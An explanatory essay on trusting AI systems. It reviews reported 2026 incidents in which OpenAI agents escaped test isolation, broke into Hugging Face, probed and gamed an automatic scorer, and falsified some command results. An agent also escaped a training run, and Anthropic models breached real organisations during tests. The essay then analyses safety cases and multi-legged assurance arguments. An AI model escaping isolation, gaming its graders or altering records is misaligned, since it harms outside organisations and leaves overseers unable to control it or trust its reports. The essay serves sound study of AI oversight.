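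OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The claim is plausible because the agents wrote so openly, but OpenAI expanded the system after learning what to look for. The outside investigators did not see the claim before OpenAI published it, and their task did not include checking it.

Hugging Face analysed its own records sooner. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI-assisted monitoring system flagged the intrusion, and staff then used a language model to analyse more than 17,000 logged events in hours rather than the usual days. Commercial models had refused to process the attack commands, so the company ran an open-weight model on its own machines.

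Records held separately by OpenAI and Hugging Face link the two companies, so this part of the account doesn't depend on one company's word. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and had found an address belonging to OpenAI during its investigation.

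The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, so they could count participants and trace how agents came to join the attack. Greenblatt writes that their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. The investigators also had no access to the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had locked it away.

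The investigators had too much text to read in the time available, so they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Readers of the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, noticed that these agents were mostly running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. In one case, the AI analyst failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators found no sign that this was deliberate, but a model from another developer would have been less likely to share the same blind spots.

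Some of those readers also objected to calling the investigation independent. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. It paid no fee, but it supplied computing credits worth about $400,000. The investigators admit that they made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. But OpenAI invited them back twice when the data proved incomplete. They also kept the right to state whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and wrote that it had not, except where noted.

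I would call this a serious inspection with restricted terms.

Only people with the transcripts can repeat the analysis, so the public cannot verify it. Embedded evaluators, which OpenAI and Anthropic promised in September, might have seen the June alert when it still mattered.

The published accounts also disagree about why the agents went to Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce correct answers for any task, but they wrongly expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. Wijk and colleagues' explanation fits this better, since agents that already had the answers had little reason to steal them. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed the motive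 to study the scorer.

The accounts of whether the agents altered their records are also hard to reconcile. Wijk and colleagues found false command results, all small in scale, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs, but an outsider can't confirm this from the reports.

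### Anthropic's tests and Australia's Medicare files

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

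OpenAI's agents got past working controls by finding flaws that nobody knew about, whereas Anthropic's disclosure points to mistakes in setting up the tests. Setup mistakes are easier to find. Before each test, an engineer can try to reach an outside address from inside the environment and cancel the test if the attempt succeeds. The law firm could ask its vendor to run the same check after every update. The check would show whether the isolation specified in the contract exists on the machine, though it would not reveal an unknown flaw.

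In another case, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the company's delay in telling the government became the issue. Hugging Face had detected the intruder in its own systems and replaced stolen credentials before OpenAI contacted it. An organisation that hasn't noticed an intrusion can't replace stolen credentials until it is told, and by then it may be unable to check the company's account, because many organisations delete their logs after a few weeks or months.

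On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* quotes the company's promise to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". That is the right rule for the law firm's clients too, since a vendor that waits until it is sure of a leak may not disclose it until the merger is public. But the firm would do better with a contract that sets a deadline for disclosure, counted from when the vendor first suspects a leak.

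### A release that test results stopped

Later in September, internal test results led OpenAI to drop the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The model had not reliably stayed within its permissions during the tests.

A few clear violations are enough to refute the claim that a model stays within its limits. Some models behave worse in tests than in real use, so relying on tests may delay a release unnecessarily, but that would do much less harm than another break-in.

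The decision is also some evidence about OpenAI, because the company gave up a product launch, but it is weaker than it would have been in June, since regulators and the press were watching by September. Outsiders can't see the test results or the standard the model failed to meet, so they can't tell whether OpenAI would make the same choice again.

Shelving a release also does not restrict internal use. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was never due for release, so a strict release policy would not have prevented the attack.

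### What the inquiries added

Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI in early August to preserve everything related to the intrusion (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). California opened a formal investigation in September and sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses the company of misleading the public about how closely it supervised its tests. No court has tested these allegations.

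The most important new claim is that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times but had publicly reported only 27 cases, according to the complaint described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If so, anyone who judged the company by its published incidents saw at most a third of them. The incidents were not necessarily successful attacks, and some may have been left off the public list because they were minor.

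The complaint also alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its isolation, an agent in a training run got out and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. In August, the company had said that staff should pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. If the complaint is right, detection had improved greatly since July, but the response fell short of the company's rule.

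The complaint and OpenAI's report differ on how OpenAI learned of the July attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it realised it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it. OpenAI's report says that its own alert came first and that the exchange with Hugging Face then revealed the connection. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives a similar sequence, but takes it from a talk by OpenAI, so it isn't independent confirmation. The messages between the two companies could settle the question.

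The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, and that the suit singled it out for something every major laboratory had found. Unlike the invited investigators, the state can issue subpoenas, but these produce evidence only if the company complies or a court forces it to.

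### How often safeguards fail, and how often they work

None of these reports gives a failure rate, because nobody has published the number of comparable runs. Eighty losses of control would be a rate of 8 per cent if there were 1,000 risky runs, but only 8 per million if there were 10 million. The 1,200 agents on the message board don't provide a rate either, because they influenced one another and many had impossible tasks.

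Counts of incidents also depend on how hard people look and how much they report, so a company that looks carefully and reports everything can appear more dangerous than one that does neither. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. Anthropic's disclosure covered events that began in April, so some of the apparent surge in July may reflect companies searching their records or deciding to publish.

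The attempts that safeguards stop are even harder to count. Suppose 80 attempts got through a barrier. It would have stopped 7,920 others if it stops 99 per cent of attempts, but only 80 if it stops half. The published cases would look the same either way. OpenAI's report mentions some blocked attempts, such as three failed efforts to reach outside addresses after the store was rebuilt, but readers know of them only because other attempts succeeded.

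Repeated experiments can supply the missing comparison. OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its models in ordinary products. In preliminary results, the models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task fell by more than a factor of 100. This result is better evidence about the safeguards than the attack, which happened without them, but it comes from OpenAI and covers one kind of test. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst. If companies also logged blocked attempts and the total number of runs, outsiders could begin to calculate how often the safeguards work.

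## Combining the three: when separate reasons add up

The three bases of trust depend on one another. In July 2026, OpenAI had records showing that its isolation was failing, but nobody used them to stop the tests in time. The same dependence exists when a law firm relies on a document assistant. The assistant's three-year record is evidence about today's assistant only if someone can show that the same version produced it. A sealed machine justifies confidence only if someone can check the seal, and outsiders can do that only if institutions pay them, let them in and protect them when they report bad news.

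Track records without outside checking are easy to find. In late November 2026, OpenAI published figures on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, had changed over time. The company hoped the figures would help developers agree on a common measure of progress, but outsiders can't verify the figures because they come from OpenAI's internal code.

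### Mutual support and vicious circles

Two claims that rest only on each other give the firm no reason to believe either. Suppose the vendor says that its access log is accurate because the machine that keeps it is isolated, and that the machine is isolated because the log shows no outside connections. An intruder could have deleted the entry that recorded the connection, so the log could look the same whether or not there had been a break-in.

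The firm can break this circular reasoning with one independent fact. An engineer can try to reach an outside address from the machine, or the vendor can copy each log entry to storage that nobody can overwrite. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI now recommends write-once storage for its agents' transcripts.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, separate two tests that a safety argument has to pass. Internal coherence means that its parts fit together, and tethering means that it rests on evidence and fact. In the philosopher Susan Haack's crossword analogy, each entry has to fit the entries that cross it and also answer its own clue. Someone who ignores the clues can still fill a grid with words that cross correctly.

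The three bases can pass both tests because each has some evidence of its own. The engineer's failed attempt to connect is evidence of the isolation, clients who check whether their secrets have appeared elsewhere add to the track record, and anyone can recompute a digest. The bases' dependence on one another is therefore ordinary mutual support, as long as somebody collects this evidence.

The institutions that pay the checkers and give them access are harder to constrain. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models from inside the company. Sam Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes narrower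 access. None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with any employee who is not on an approved list.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms. Its team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed objected that these arrangements make it easy for the company to hide things. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

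Apollo can test models and study training records itself, so part of its report will rest on its own evidence. But for what Apollo learns from staff, readers may still be relying on OpenAI's word, because Apollo depends on the company to confirm it. Apollo may at least say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, so readers will know where evidence is missing.

### How two arguments fail together

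Suppose the firm has two arguments that the assistant doesn't leak, either of which would be enough if sound. The first, from isolation, has a 5 per cent chance of being unsound, and the second, from a test record, has a 10 per cent chance. If the two are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5 per cent.

Suppose both arguments depend on the assumption that text can leave the machine only through one known exit, which the engineers guarded and the testers watched for leaks. If there is a second exit, both arguments fail. Say the chance of that is 3 per cent, which is already included in the 5 and 10 per cent.

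1. The first argument fails for reasons of its own in 5 − 3 = 2 per cent of all cases, and the second in 10 − 3 = 7 per cent.
2. These failures all fall within the 97 per cent of cases where the shared assumption is true. Within those cases, the rates are 0.02 ÷ 0.97 = 2.06 per cent and 0.07 ÷ 0.97 = 7.22 per cent.
3. If the separate faults are independent, both occur in 0.0206 × 0.0722 = 0.149 per cent of those cases, which is 0.144 per cent of all cases.
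4. Adding the 3 per cent in which the shared assumption is false gives about 3.1 per cent.

The risk is more than six times the 0.5 per cent that simple multiplication gives, and nearly all of it comes from the shared assumption. If the engineers removed every other fault from the isolation argument, the risk would fall only to 3 per cent. If they searched for a second exit and halved the doubt about the shared assumption, the risk would fall to about 1.6 per cent.

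Multiplying the risks that each argument fails is also wrong when one argument depends on the other. If the track record counts only because an attestation shows which version produced it, the conclusion loses its support when either the record or the attestation fails. With independent risks of 5 and 10 per cent, the chance of that is 5 + 10 − 0.5 = 14.5 per cent. A firm that treated the two as separate arguments would put its risk at 0.5 per cent.

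### Arguments with two legs

Engineers had used pairs of arguments for years before anyone worked out how much confidence they add. The safety case for Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, for example, defended the software of its main protection system by citing both the quality of the process that produced it and direct examination of the finished product. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) made what they called a tentative start on a theory of such arguments, each of which they call a leg.

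Each leg of the argument rests on evidence and assumptions. Let *α* be the chance that the claim is false even though the evidence is favourable and the assumptions are true. Let *p* be the chance that the assumptions are false, and suppose, pessimistically, that the claim is false whenever they are. The doubt left by one leg is then at most *α*(1 − *p*) + *p*. If *α* and *p* are both 10 per cent, this limit is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.19, so the leg gives 81 per cent confidence. More testing of the same kind reduces *α* but not *p*, so it cannot bring the limit below 10 per cent.

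A second leg helps with *p*. If *r* is the chance that both sets of assumptions are false, the doubt left by two such legs is at most *α*(1 − *r*) + *r*:

| Chance that both sets of assumptions are false | Confidence from two legs |
|---|---|
| 10% (they always fail together) | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% (as if independent) | 89.1% |
| 0% (they never fail together) | 90% |

In the first row, the second leg adds nothing. The gains in the other rows are small partly because Bloomfield and Littlewood assumed that two valid legs are no more convincing than one. When they assumed instead that two valid legs are conclusive, the figure for independent legs was 97.2 per cent.

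Legs of different kinds can give higher confidence, even on pessimistic assumptions. A mathematical proof that a program has no faults leaves no doubt if its assumptions are true, so with *p* at 10 per cent it gives 90 per cent confidence. Combining the proof with the test record that gave 81 per cent raises confidence to 98.1 per cent, provided their assumptions are independent. The law firm should therefore prefer a proof about the program around the model to a second record of the same kind. The legs still affect each other, because a single leak in testing would refute a proof that such leaks are impossible.

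Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that assumptions are often independent. An engineer who finds that one assumption was false learns that people understood the system less well than they thought, and so should trust the other assumption less. Even in physics, where many laboratories were checking one another, a study that Bloomfield and Littlewood cite found that physicists had overstated the accuracy of measured constants, such as the speed of light, for more than a century.

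### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled a safety system with a testing leg and a verification leg. In testing, a procedure called an oracle decides whether each response is correct. In verification, somebody proves that the program does what its specification requires. The claim is that the system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. One set of numbers gave these levels of confidence:

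| | Without verification | After successful verification |
|---|---|---|
| Without testing | 80.0% | 96.6% |
| After 10,006 tests with no failure | 99.96% | 96.7% |

Test results and successful verification each raise confidence on their own. But someone who has already seen the test results should become less confident on learning that verification also succeeded, with their doubt growing almost ninetyfold.

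Passing verification weakens the earlier test evidence here because it raises the probability that the specification is wrong. In Littlewood and Wright's example, a program written to a correct specification has only about a 1 per cent chance of being perfect, so verification would nearly always find a fault. They assume that any program would pass verification against a wrong specification. A pass is therefore over 100 times as likely if the specification is wrong as if it is correct, and after a pass that probability rises from about 0.04 to 3.7 per cent. They also assume that a wrong specification usually goes with a faulty oracle, which would have missed failures in the tests.

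Something similar could happen to the law firm. Suppose its leak detector and its auditor both use one list of what counts as confidential, with a 0.1 per cent chance that the list is badly wrong. If the list is right, the clean record makes the firm certain that it can trust the vendor. If the list is wrong, the firm's confidence is only 50 per cent. Its overall confidence is therefore 99.95 per cent. The auditor then reports a perfect result, which only 1 per cent of vendors achieve when the list is right but all achieve when it is wrong. The chance that the list is wrong rises to 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01), or 9.1 per cent, and the firm's confidence falls to about 95.5 per cent.

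This can't happen if the claim, when true, guarantees the favourable result. Littlewood and Wright prove that in their model, failure-free tests never lower confidence that a system is perfect, because a perfect system never fails a test. Similarly, if the vendor's assistant never leaks, as claimed, every document will be clean, so another clean document can't count against the claim. A perfect audit can still count against it, because an assistant that never leaks might fail an audit on its paperwork.

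Littlewood and Wright leave open whether real experts hold beliefs that would produce the paradox, and some of their numbers look unrealistic, such as near-certainty that the specification is correct. With more ordinary numbers, the second leg helped. Two legs that each left 12 per cent doubt left 4.5 per cent together, though multiplying the two doubts would give 1.4 per cent. Before paying for more evidence, the firm should ask how likely the same result would be if an assumption behind its existing evidence were false.

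### Writing the argument down

A safety case sets such an argument out so that others can attack it. For the assistant, it might contain:

- **Claim:** in this firm's use, the assistant doesn't reveal a client's documents to anyone outside that client's team.
- **Argument:** text can leave the machine only through a small program, and that program delivers memos only to lawyers on the team.
- **Evidence:** an attestation of the program, an expert's reading of its code, and the results of attempts to get text out by other routes.
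- **Known reasons for doubt**, which engineers call defeaters: a backup may hold a readable copy, and a lawyer may forward a memo that hints at more than she notices.

British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute began researching them for AI in 2024, and its staff have since published sketches, including one arguing that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks. Feakins and colleagues object that this sketch goes directly from evidence to the claim "no risk of novel cyberattack", with no argument connecting them. That argument would have to rule out the possibility that the model failed a set of hacking tasks for reasons that wouldn't stop it elsewhere.

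OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, adds that several senior managers should review each case and that any one of them should be able to veto the run. But the managers share an employer, so their errors may not be independent.

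OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes layers of protection that reduce dependence on any one safeguard, and says the company should not rely on isolation alone. The company relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, and more on the model's own conduct after release. But layers that share an assumption can fail together, as in July, when a single store of software packages broke three separations at once.

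Critics object to the safety case itself. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, when they should look for ways it is dangerous. She worries about confirmation bias, the habit of noticing what fits one's existing beliefs. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that only rubber-stamp a decision. They see a related fault in much work on AI, where researchers argue that a model is safe because tests at release found nothing wrong. An aircraft, by contrast, is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and test flights only add to the evidence that it is safe.

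The best-known failure to keep these reasons separate involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its makers had recently completed a safety case that missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case should have provided a separate reason to trust the aircraft, but its writers already believed its conclusion because of the flying record, so it added almost nothing to that record.

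Listing defeaters is a remedy only if the authors take them seriously. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that authors can inflate confidence by choosing weak defeaters, because answering an easy objection looks rigorous. It proposes recording why somebody raised each doubt, how serious it is, and why anyone later dismissed it. Barrett and colleagues worry that AI-written documents may be coherent even though nobody responsible understands them. They would have the decision-maker show that she can explain, challenge and revise the argument, but they have not yet tried their tests on anyone. A simpler remedy is to pay a second team to argue that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues reply that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have rejected such "risk cases". But those were meant to replace safety cases, so their rejection doesn't show that the two would work badly side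 by side.

### A shopping list, a contract and a state secret

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) treats how much confidence a decision requires and how much an argument provides as separate questions, both central to a safety case. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports a proposal that applies this to AI development, with developers showing that their safeguards are adequate before they build more powerful systems.

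For the assistant, the required confidence depends mostly on the cost of a leak. Suppose a user will accept an expected loss of one cent per document. The costs here are invented, and the last column uses the rule of three and assumes that somebody would notice every leak:

| Document | Cost of a leak | Highest acceptable leak rate | Clean documents needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping list | $1 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
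| Ordinary contract | $5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1.5 million |
| State secret | $1 billion | 1 in 100 billion | 300 billion |

For the shopping list, the user relies almost entirely on the vendor's track record, and its two million clean documents are far more than enough to justify that. She has no isolation and checks nothing, but neither precaution would be worth even a minute of her time. If the list includes a pregnancy test or a drug for a serious illness, a leak could harm her much more, and she should treat the list like a medical record.

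For a company's contracts, the same record is just long enough if every leak is discovered. If only one in ten is, the firm needs 15 million clean documents and has two million. The firm therefore has to rely most on isolation, with a fresh copy of the assistant for each client and one guarded exit. Public verification lets the firm confirm that this arrangement is in use. The firm still lacks good evidence about what the model will write to people it may contact. A safety case from the model's developer would help, but Barrett and colleagues report that developers don't currently give customers such cases. The firm can justifiably rely on the assistant for ordinary contracts if the isolation passes its checks. For the papers of a $5 million merger, the firm should also make sure that the assistant's text reaches only lawyers working on the deal.

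A track record gives a state almost no reason to trust the assistant with its secrets. At the assistant's usual pace, 300 billion documents would take about 450,000 years, and a state willing to lose $10 per document would still need about 450. The existing record also comes from clients whom foreign intelligence services may never have targeted. The public can verify only part of the system, because a state can use published software and check its digests but won't publish the layout of its secure rooms. Inspectors with security clearance have to check the rest, and outsiders can't repeat those checks.

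The case for trust then depends almost entirely on isolation. A state could not justify relying on the vendor's ordinary service, but it could justify a narrower use. It would run its own copy of the model on a machine with no outside connection, in a building it guards, and wipe the copy after each task. It would also restrict the output to people already cleared for every document the copy had been given. A hidden flaw could still cause the model to put a secret into a memo, but anyone allowed to read the memo would already be cleared to know that secret.
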